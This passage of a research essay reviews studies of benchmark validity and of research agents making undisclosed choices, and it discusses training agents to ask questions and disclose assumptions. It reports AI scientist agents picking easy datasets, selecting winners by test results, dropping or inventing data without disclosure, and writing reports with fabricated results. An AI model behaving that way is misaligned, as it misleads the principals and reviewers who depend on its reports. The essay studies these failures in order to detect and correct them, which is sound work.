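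|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of this quality? | A doctor would recognize the questions as medicine |
| Content | Does it cover every important part? | An exam with nothing on children's health would not |
| Ecological | Does it resemble the real setting? | Patients don't offer four answers to choose from |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast later performance? | High scorers should do well with real patients' records |
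| Criterion | Does it agree with a standard people already trust? | Experienced doctors should also rate the high scorers' advice highly |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other tests of the same quality? | The same chatbots should do well on a second medical exam |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from tests of other qualities? | The ranking shouldn't simply match the ranking on a history quiz |

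A test can pass some of these checks and fail others. Medical exam questions clearly look relevant to medicine, but *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites research in which high exam scores did not predict models' performance on real clinical records.

### Critiques from 2021

Benchmarks were first used to help make narrow decisions. In the 1960s, buyers used them to compare computers. From the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation competed on shared data with a common scorer, which let them check their progress every hour instead of twice a year. Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful, but object to treating ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, or GLUE, a set of language tests, as a measure of general ability to see or to understand language.

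Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book, where a Muppet visits a collection of everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that general benchmarks are just as arbitrary, because designers put together whatever tasks were at hand instead of deriving them from a theory of the ability. Their argument refutes any claim that a benchmark covers everything, but a modest set of tasks might still predict performance on many others, which would have to be tested with data.

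*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines individual questions in four benchmarks meant to detect stereotypes. The title comes from a test in one of them, StereoSet. After the sentence "I really like Norweigan salmon" (the misspelling is in the original), a language model has to prefer one of two continuations. In one, an exchange student is the star of the school's art shows and plays, and in the other, the star of its football team. StereoSet labels this a test of stereotypes about race. But the opening sentence is about salmon, Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, and it's unclear which continuation a fair model should prefer.

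Blodgett and colleagues labeled a sample of about 100 tests from each dataset. The share with no flaws ranged from 0% in one part of StereoSet to 58% in Winogender, a benchmark about gender and occupations. The researchers distinguish flaws in the construct from flaws in the operationalization. A typo is a flaw in the operationalization, and an editor can fix it. In another benchmark, one test compares bets on a Scottish horse and an American horse. Its flaw is in the construct, because nobody had worked out what counts as a harmful stereotype, so correcting the wording wouldn't help.

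In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied what researchers were trying to achieve. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked every sentence that presented some property as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. 68% named no societal need for the work, and 98% mentioned no possible harm.

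A paper's failure to mention a value is weak evidence about what its authors care about, since they had little space and were writing for reviewers. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines values such as performance in ways that favor those who already have power, a claim that takes more interpretation than the counts do. Still, the counts help explain an agent's defaults, because an agent that looks up how other people measured success will find accuracy and speed almost everywhere, but rarely a measure of who benefits. This imbalance may be smaller across computer science as a whole. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applied a similar method to 100 abstracts from several subfields and found fairness and ethics, as well as societal implications, among the ten most common values.

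### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how designers work using a much larger sample. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024, for words about benchmarks and language models. This left 2,189 papers. They used GPT-4o mini to screen out those that didn't fit, which left 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how it did so and what its designers concluded.

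In 78.2% of the papers, the designers defined the quality they were measuring. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the quality has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". That leaves only about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition.

Designers often used whatever questions were available, which Bean and colleagues call convenience sampling. They relied on it entirely in 12.3% of benchmarks and partly in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. AIME, for example, is a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score on a benchmark built from AIME is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

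Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model answers 82% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 79%. If their results are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. An agent that picks the top model on such a leaderboard may be picking at random.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

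- Define the quality, including what the definition leaves out.
- Keep other skills from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Check whether models saw the questions in training.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Study the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the test measures the quality.

GSM8K meets only some of these recommendations. Its designers wrote original problems, described them clearly and compared models over several runs. But the problems mix reading comprehension with reasoning, and the designers did not analyze errors. Models also do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because they had already seen the ones in GSM8K. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity from anyone who uses it to measure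 logical reasoning in general.

They advise designers to report how ratings for bias or harm are distributed and whether groups of raters differ, because raters may genuinely disagree. If 70 raters find a joke harmless and 30 find it degrading, designers who record only the majority's view are making a value judgment about whose opinion counts.

The review covers academic conferences, so it leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review. When two reviewers read the same paper, they also agreed only moderately, which isn't surprising, since people can disagree about whether a definition is "contested."

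### Checking the labels against models' scores

By 2025, most designers gave definitions, and 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. Nobody made the same count in 2021, so it's hard to tell how much practice has improved. But researchers now have scores from enough models to test whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest.

Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is supposed to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should rank them differently.

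Safety benchmarks often failed the first of these tests. Rankings on benchmarks of bias, refusal or unsafe content detection were frequently unrelated, and sometimes opposed, to rankings on other benchmarks with the same label. A concept like bias may have many parts that aren't correlated, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Either way, if a principal asks an agent for the least biased model, the answer may depend on which bias benchmark the agent happens to choose.

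Benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge had the opposite problem. Their rankings agreed, but a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as well as two benchmarks of the same kind, so the scores don't show that the two kinds measure different abilities. This partly answers Raji and colleagues, because a high score on one capability benchmark is decent evidence that a model is generally strong, though weak evidence that it has the particular ability the benchmark is named for.

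BBQ is labeled a benchmark of social bias, but its scores may also reflect how well a model reasons. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased one that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. AI companies often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model, so an agent that compares models on their published bias scores may in effect be choosing the best reasoner.

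Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or free answers graded by a language model) was also a better predictor of similar rankings than a shared concept. Format looks like a technical detail, and few principals would expect to be asked about it.

A more ambitious attempt to measure construct validity comes from Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles, which range from logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. Social scientists analyze such data with a factor model:

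*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a model's scores, *f* its hidden capabilities, *L* a table of how much each test draws on each capability, and *e* whatever is specific to a single test. When Kearns fitted this equation, one capability explained 72% of the variation the tests shared. Other researchers had interpreted a similar result as general intelligence. Kearns argues that the capability is mostly a proxy for model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything.

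Kearns therefore built a version in which size influences the capabilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Two large capabilities replaced the single dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation. The third largest explained 14% and mattered for similar puzzles to the second-largest capability in the first model. The curve probably accounts for most of the change from one dominant capability to two, since a version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same shares. The full version also predicted scores on puzzles left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant.

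So the thesis offers a promising method and evidence against reading too much into one general factor, more than a working measure of validity. It also covers only multiple-choice puzzles and no safety tests. Statistics can group related tests, but a person still has to name each group. Kearns suggests that one group needs "semantic intuition" because it includes sarcasm and common-sense questions about causes, but someone else could choose another name based on the same numbers.

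### AI scientists that choose their own benchmarks

Research agents now make some of these decisions themselves. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each example is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol, determines whether to accept it.

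To test how the systems choose benchmarks, they offered each one 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked it to pick four. The datasets had random five-letter names and came in a different order each time. Each was listed with the best result so far, which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice.

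The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had the earlier results. Without them, it chose about equally from all five levels, and the easiest level's share was 18.0%. The system may have been choosing datasets that would give it high scores, or it may have treated a high earlier score as a sign of a good dataset. In either case, someone reading a paper about four easy datasets can't tell that harder ones were available.

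To test how the systems chose a metric, the researchers made up two versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colors. Neither is better. The researchers mislabeled some of the test data to make one metric or the other look worse, then checked which one the systems reported. Each system had 40 runs.

Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended on the order in which Luo and colleagues listed them. When the shape metric came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When the color metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs, but in 16 it used neither and reported something else, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately chose the more flattering metric.

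The same habits could easily affect people's interests in tasks that involve more than colored shapes. If the clinic's manager asked for a speech recognizer that works well "overall and for every accent", an agent that measured only overall performance, because it was mentioned first, would recommend model A. An agent that replaced both measures with its own would override a choice the manager had already made.

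### Picking the winner after seeing the test results

Machine-learning researchers normally set aside test data and use it only once, after using other data to choose a method. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70%. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score will vary by about 1.4 points by chance. If the errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average, and a researcher who reports only that score will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

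Luo and colleagues checked whether the two systems select results this way. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked by their results on the training and validation data. In one condition the test results followed the same order, and in the other the researchers reversed that order, so the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. They ran 200 trials per condition.

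| | Picked the best candidate, normal order | Picked the best candidate, reversed test results | Picked the worst candidate, normal order | Picked the worst candidate, reversed test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let the test results influence their choice, The AI Scientist v2 more strongly. This is a methodological error, not a value judgment, because no principal who understood how an inflated score came about would want it. But it makes value-laden choices harder to get right. A manager weighing a gain in accuracy against longer waits needs to know how large the gain really is.

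The systems did not train on the test data, but in 7 of 40 runs they used only part of the data they had been given or made up new data, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. A summary of Kasirzadeh (2025) in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on the same study, states that the systems did train on the test data, but the paper itself reports no such case.

### What the logs and code add

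Luo and colleagues then asked whether an outsider could detect such problems. For each of four kinds of flaw, they gave an AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The reviewer was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Its accuracy at detecting an unsuitable choice of benchmark rose from 57.5% to 72.5%.

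The improvement is large, but the reviewer with full access still raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag about 78 of the flawed projects and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be mistaken. The researchers inserted some flaws by hand because the systems rarely produced them, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They provided the logs and code together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. An auditor could learn more by rerunning the work with a different metric.

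Both systems date from 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a model far weaker than current ones. Newer agents may well have stopped choosing datasets by their place in a list. Selection by test results is less likely to disappear on its own, because the software shows those results to the component that picks the winner, and a developer would have to hide them.

### A valid measure of something else

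Even if the two systems had chosen their benchmarks and metrics with perfect rigor, their principals might still have wanted something different. Construct validity checks compare a measure with a stated construct, but they are little help in deciding which construct to state. Blodgett and colleagues asked only that a benchmark be based on some clear idea of stereotyping. They did not look for any particular idea, and they accept that researchers may reasonably focus on different groups or different aspects.

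The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows both the use of such checks and their limit. Its stated purpose was to predict health needs, but it predicted costs, so their test of validity could expose the mismatch. But suppose an agent is asked to "find patients for our care program" and writes in its plan that it will look for those with the highest expected costs. Cost is now the stated construct. The agent can define it precisely, sample patients at random, report its uncertainty and predict costs equally well for Black and White patients. It would then follow nearly all of Bean and colleagues' advice and still pass over the same sick people the hospital software missed.

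*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes a school of thought in psychology that comes closer to the principal's question. Samuel Messick's 1989 account ties validity to how people interpret and use a score. On this view, a medical exam might be valid for checking what a chatbot knows but not for deciding whether it should answer worried parents at night. Someone still has to specify the use, and if the goal is vague, that will often be the agent.

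Bean and colleagues' advice to state what a definition leaves out would help here, as long as the principal sees the statement. If the clinic wanted the "safest" chatbot for its patients, the agent could write that "safe" means refusing harmful requests, and that the score doesn't count harmless questions that go unanswered. A manager could object to that without knowing anything about validity.

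## Training agents to surface their choices

A manager can object to an agent's definition of "safe" only if the agent mentions it. Developers have written some rules that call for agents to disclose such choices, and they have trained some models to ask better questions. So far, that training deals mostly with missing facts rather than undecided values.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document revised on October 29, 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes two parts relevant to hidden choices. One explains how a model should use conversations,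 memories and other context to work out what people intend and prefer. The other calls on models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

An agent could follow the first part but neglect the second. For example, it could guess that the clinic's manager would prefer model B, the recognizer that works better on the minority accent, and install it without comment.

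OpenAI also expects agents to work independently, filling in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects (*Our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026). In an older version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Choosing a metric is sensitive to such assumptions, but it doesn't delete files or send emails, so an agent that watches mainly for side effects may not stop to think about it.

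Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) gives similar guidance. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, including standards the person didn't state, without assuming too much about what they "really" want. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible.

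These rules leave a lot to the model's judgment, so the accompanying examples matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the revised Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

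### When a question is worth the interruption

Decision theory offers a more definite rule than "as appropriate". An agent should ask when the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of interrupting:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *c* is the loss from asking the question. Suppose *L* is 10 and *c* is 2. If the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, it expects to lose 3 by guessing, so it should ask. If the chance is 10%, it expects to lose only 1, so it should proceed and state its assumption in the report.

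Stating the assumption helps because the principal may catch a mistake. Suppose reading the statement adds a loss of 0.2, the manager notices a wrong assumption half the time, and redoing the work then brings the total loss to 4 instead of 10. A wrong guess now leads to an average loss of 7.

| Expected cost | 30% chance of a wrong guess | 10% chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and don't mention it | 3.0 | 1.0 |
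| Guess and state the assumption | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask first | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When an agent can state its assumption, asking for clarification becomes worthwhile at about a 26% chance of error, up from 20%. Following Anthropic's advice to keep choices reversible also raises this threshold, because wrong guesses are then easier to correct.

The simple rule assumes that an answer will prevent the mistake. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a more general version:

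value of a question = (best expected result once the answer is known) − (best expected result now)

The first term is an average over the answers the person might give. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and the question has no value. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would teach the agent something about them but not which flight to book, so it should ask when they need to arrive.

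### How the rule fails

An agent that misjudges the stakes can correctly apply the rule for when to ask and still get the wrong answer. Suppose the clinic's agent estimates the loss from a wrong ranking rule at 3, because someone would have to redo a table. With a 30% chance of error, the expected loss is 0.9, so it doesn't ask. If the true loss is 10, because some patients will get worse transcripts for years, it should have asked. The agent also has to decide whose losses to count, which is itself a value judgment. If it counts only the manager's, it may leave the patients' worse transcripts out of the calculation.

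An agent that never notices a choice can't apply the rule to it. It has in effect set *p* to zero, which makes the product zero however high the stake, so telling the agent to ask more readily won't help. Failing to notice may be the more common problem, since the agents in the UNDERSPEC-DR experiments rarely showed any sign of recognizing a gap.

Small risks also add up. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent choices, each with a 10% chance of being wrong and a loss of 10 if it is. The agent has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong, and its expected loss is 20. If asking the manager a single question counts as a loss of 2, an agent that considers its choices one at a time will never ask, because the expected loss from each guess is only 1. But one message containing all 20 questions interrupts the manager only once. If that counts as a loss of 8, sending the message is much better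 than guessing.

### Rewarding questions that look good

Developers can't give an agent the numbers for this rule, so they try to use reinforcement learning to teach it when to ask. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. People can't answer thousands of practice questions, so another language model usually plays a user with a goal that the agent can't see.

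Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to handle bookings for hotels, restaurants and trains. They generated about 25,000 practice conversations in which the user's request was ambiguous at some point. At each such point the model wrote out its reasoning and then a question, with markers around each, and earned two rewards:

- The format reward was 1 if the model used both markers correctly. It could receive partial credit for reasoning without a question.
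- For the quality reward, an AI judge rated the question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and whether it would move the task forward.

The model got no reward for completing a booking, but after training it completed 46.2% of test tasks, up from 25.6%, and the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

Reinforcement learning may not account for most of the improvement. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried a simpler method that shows the model pairs of conversations with the same goal, one with the clarifying question and one without. That method reached 45.7%, which is within the margin of error of the reinforcement learning result, so the improvement seems to come from showing the model the difference a question makes.

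The rewards do more to teach a model how to ask questions than when not to ask them because, as Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge, nothing penalizes a needless question. They also drew their training and test conversations from the same part of one dataset, so the method might do worse on conversations from other sources.

### Rewarding information

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge's approval could be misleading. They trained a separate model, called a clarifier, to watch a customer-service agent and interrupt with a question when needed. A clarifier trained to get the judge's approval raised the agent's success rate on retail tasks from 16.5% to 18.3%, but lowered it from 14.3% to 8.0% on airline tasks, which were not in the training.

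Their alternative measures how much an exchange reveals about the user's goal. It works as follows:

1. The clarifier reads the conversation so far. The program records how probable the model finds the text of the user's true goal.
2. The clarifier asks a question, and a simulated user answers. This user is deliberately strict and gives details only in response to a specific question.
3. The program measures the probability of the same text again, now with the question and answer included.
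4. The reward is the increase in the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

If the clarifier doesn't ask, nothing changes and the reward is zero. If an irrelevant exchange makes the true goal look less probable, the reward is negative. After about 200 training steps the average reward was around 0.15, so a typical exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more probable.

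With this clarifier, the average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and tasks took 0.3 more steps on average. The gain is modest, and there were only 50 airline tasks, so each counted for two percentage points. But missing information wasn't the main obstacle for some of these agents. One succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when given the vague requests, and on only 18% when Deng and colleagues gave it the user's full intent.

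Information isn't always useful, as the flight example shows. This reward would encourage a clarifier to ask about the airline if the traveler's true goal mentioned one.

### Learning to ask within a limit

Pranav M R and colleagues limited the number of questions the model could ask and rewarded it for recovering what the user had left out. They used image generation, where it is easy to hide details and check whether the model recovers them.

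The researchers started with long descriptions of photographs and had a language model divide each one into separate details. They removed between 1 and 15 details and turned the rest into an ordinary request. During training, the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, and a simulated user with the full description answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description and was rewarded for the share of missing details it included.

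Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better. The assistant was less good at deciding when to stop asking. When it was allowed to stop at any point, it asked fewer questions and recovered less.

Unlike the other three teams, Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their assistant on people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to reproduce a photograph by writing a request and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they wished. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, they finished about a minute and a half sooner and their images came slightly closer to the photograph. However, its questions and their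 answers were longer, so participants read and wrote more words overall.

The reward counts every detail equally, but which details matter to a person depends on their purpose. The researchers point out that in a picture of a family at breakfast, the type of wood in the table matters more than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalog. They found that weighting details by importance hardly changed their results, but a language model had assigned the weights without any information about what the pictures were for.

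### Comparing runs with and without the question

CLEAT comes closest to measuring what a question is worth to the agent that asks it. The training goes through these steps:

1. The program pauses the agent partway through a task and fixes the simulated user's hidden goal.
2. It takes a possible subject for a question, such as budget or travel date, from a menu.
3. It runs the rest of the task several times with that question added, and several times without it. In the runs without it, the agent may still ask questions of its own.
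4. It subtracts the average score without the question from the average score with it. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.8, the question was worth 0.3.
5. It uses these results to train two things: a small controller that predicts which questions will be worth asking, and the agent itself, which learns to make better use of the answers.

The program then repeats the process with the improved agent. Repeating it matters because an agent needs fewer questions as it gets better at guessing, but gains more from each question as it gets better at using the answers. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller partway through, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

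CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, using the small model Qwen3-4B. On travel planning it succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. Several of its other leads were about a point or less and could be due to chance. The agent still succeeded on 59.5% of the travel tasks after the researchers removed the controller, so it kept much of what it had learned.

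Huang and colleagues also tried choosing practice questions by how much information they would yield. In two of six settings, this did worse than using no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

The menu limits what such an agent can learn to ask. If a menu for the clinic's task listed budget, deadline and software but left out accents, no amount of comparison would teach the agent to ask about accents.

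### One hidden answer

In all four methods, as in the benchmarks made by deleting details, the simulated user already has a goal, and the agent's job is to discover it. Deng and colleagues' reward can't be calculated for a manager who has never thought about how to weigh one accent against another, because it depends on the probability of a text stating the true goal, and no such text exists. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had a fixed photograph to look at, and that people who delegate work may have uncertain or changing preferences.

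Rewarding the result can also teach an agent to hide a value-laden choice. Suppose that 90% of simulated managers prefer model A and 10% prefer B, with the same penalties as before. Choosing A for everyone without asking loses 1 on average, and asking loses 2, so training favors an agent that silently picks A. That would be sensible for most missing facts, but here one manager in ten gets a recognizer they would have rejected and never learns that there was an alternative. A line in the final report would help that manager and take little effort to write, but none of the four methods rewards an agent for including one.

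An agent can also answer correctly without resolving every unclear part of a request. On one set of questions with missing information, CLEAT's agent answered 48.4% correctly but settled every missing point in only 34.9%. It must therefore sometimes have reached the right answer by luck or a good guess, and a reward for the right answer doesn't distinguish these cases from careful clarification.

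### Rewarding an honest account

In its work on "confessions", published in December 2025, OpenAI directly rewards models for disclosure. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it complied with its instructions, in letter and in spirit, and on any judgment calls it made. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that took a shortcut loses no reward by admitting it.

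Keeping the two rewards separate would also help reveal hidden choices. An agent rewarded for its results has a reason to leave out anything that makes them look less certain, and rewarding the report separately removes that reason.

A confession, like an answer to one of Arcadia's check-ins, can't include a choice the model never noticed. Whoever grades the confession also has to know which judgment calls it should include. It arrives only after the work is done, which is fine for a 15-minute analysis but can waste a lot of time if the analysis took six days.

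### A proposal: one goal from several principals

To reward an agent for noticing value-laden choices, a grader needs practice tasks in which it already knows where those choices are. One way to create them is to give the agent the same goal on behalf of principals with different values. This is a proposal, not an established method, and it would work as follows:

1. Developers write one vague request, such as "find the best speech recognizer for our clinic", and several principals who might send it. One wants the fewest errors overall, another wants the best service for the worst-served patients, and a third cares most about keeping recordings private.
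2. The agent does the task once for each principal, with that principal's priorities spelled out.
3. A program compares the runs and finds where they made different choices. It changes these choices one at a time and checks which option each principal would prefer. A choice is divergent if at least two principals clearly prefer different options.
4. The agent then gets the request without any priorities. It does the work, lists the choices that it thinks the principal should know about, and earns a reward for each divergent choice it names.

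For the clinic, the ranking rule is a divergent choice because the first principal prefers model A and the second prefers model B. How to split the audio is not a divergent choice, because all three principals want whatever matches the clinic's software.

Spelling out the priorities in step 2 matters because repeated runs can all overlook the same issue, as AIDE's did with skin tone. A run for a principal who asked about skin tone in detail would have looked different.

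The reward also needs a penalty, or the agent will list everything. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each divergent choice it lists and loses 0.25 for each other choice. In a task with 20 choices, of which 3 are divergent, an agent that lists exactly those 3 scores 3. One that lists all 20 scores 3 − 17 × 0.25 = −1.25, which is worse than the 0 it would get for listing nothing. The agent does best to list any choice with more than a 20% chance of being divergent, because at 20% the expected gain (0.2 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 0.25). A larger penalty would produce shorter lists and more omissions, so whoever sets it is deciding how bad it is to omit a divergent choice compared with listing one that isn't.

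Developers would also be making a value judgment when they decide how large a difference counts as a clear preference. With B, the first principal loses 1.6 points of overall accuracy, while with A, the second loses 20 points of accuracy for the worst-served group. These losses measure different things, and the principals disagree about their relative importance, so comparing the numbers can't establish that B is the better compromise. The method therefore uses only which option each principal prefers.

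The choice of principals matters most. If a language model invents them, they may have only the concerns that language models already generate. Interviews with real users would be a better source, since the women who used the farming apps in Bangladesh raised a problem that the developers hadn't. Some profiles should describe people the work affects, such as patients, even though the agent reports to the manager. To check that the agent has learned more than a list of familiar concerns, developers could leave some values out of training and test whether it identifies choices that depend on them.

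The cost seems manageable for short tasks. With three principals and eight choices to check, a task would need about a dozen runs, or roughly $20 at the price of Miao and colleagues' immigration analyses. Changing one choice at a time would miss choices that matter only in combination. For projects that take days, developers would probably have to train on smaller tasks and hope the habit carries over to the longer ones.

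### Objections to more disclosure

People get tired of questions. Pranav M R and colleagues' participants could answer up to 15 per round, but typically stopped at three. Many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey approved agents' actions without close review, and a manager who gets a question every hour may do the same. Too many questions can also hurt the agent's performance. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, success rose as they allowed the clarifier more questions, then leveled off or fell. An agent should therefore need a stronger reason for each further question, and save its interruptions for choices that would be hard to reverse.

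Moving the other choices into the report creates a different problem, because few people read a long list of caveats. Training could test whether the disclosure works. Another model would play each principal in turn, read only the first 150 words of the report, and pick an option. The agent would earn a reward for each pick that matches that principal's priorities. It would earn little if it put the ranking rule on page 14, because the other model would not see the rule before picking.

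The same test makes it harder for the agent to steer the principal. Suppose the agent writes that A is the more accurate model, though B does somewhat better on a less common accent. This is true, but it would probably lead both of the first two principals to choose A when only one of them should. If the agent instead gives both models' accuracy overall and on that accent, each principal can choose correctly. The agent gains nothing on average from wording that favors one option when its readers want different things. However, people may respond to emphasis and order differently from the models that stand in for them, so developers would need to repeat the test with human readers.

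An agent might also learn to end every report with a remark that results may vary between groups, which is nearly always true and doesn't help the manager. Developers can discourage this by including tasks where no choice is divergent. In Beck and colleagues' tests, for example, one recognizer had both the lowest average error and the lowest error on its worst accent, so a warning about a trade-off between those two aims would have been false. The grader could also require a figure for each option and check the figures by running the analysis both ways.

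None of this would show that real principals end up with decisions they stand by. Developers could test that by giving some clinic managers a report from an agent with this training and others a report from an ordinary agent, then asking each manager to choose a recognizer. Afterward, the developers would show all the managers the full results for every group of patients and ask whether they wanted to change their choice. If the training works, fewer of the managers who read the trained agent's report should want to change.

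## Auditing the choices an agent made

Even an agent well trained to disclose its choices will leave some out of its report, and a principal who has only the report is unlikely to notice. To find the omitted choices, an auditor has to examine the work itself, either by reconstructing it from the code and logs or by rerunning it with different choices.

### Why readers miss the alternatives

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's answer against the aquarium's website, finds it correct and buys the tickets. At the entrance, the teacher faces a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Checking the agent's steps doesn't help, because the teacher had never thought about residency.

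The researchers then tested 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each participant saw AI-generated analyses of two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have affairs. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine for the other. The single analysis was always the one with the lowest or highest result of the nine. Participants gave their own estimates before and after seeing the analyses.

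When participants saw several analyses, they moved an average of 0.28 less toward an extreme result, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means adopting it. They also spent over two minutes longer reading and found the task harder. Showing nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing three. The study probably exaggerates the danger of seeing only one analysis, since an agent's result won't always be the most extreme one available. But when the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative variable or model. A clinic manager with no training in statistics would probably do no better.

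Expert review doesn't solve this problem. Miao and colleagues found that reviewers passed most of the reports from agents with opposite beliefs. Agents can also fabricate results. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others repeated the published finding about soccer referees without analyzing the data. The team's AI auditor therefore had to check the reported figures against the code's output.

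### The m-value

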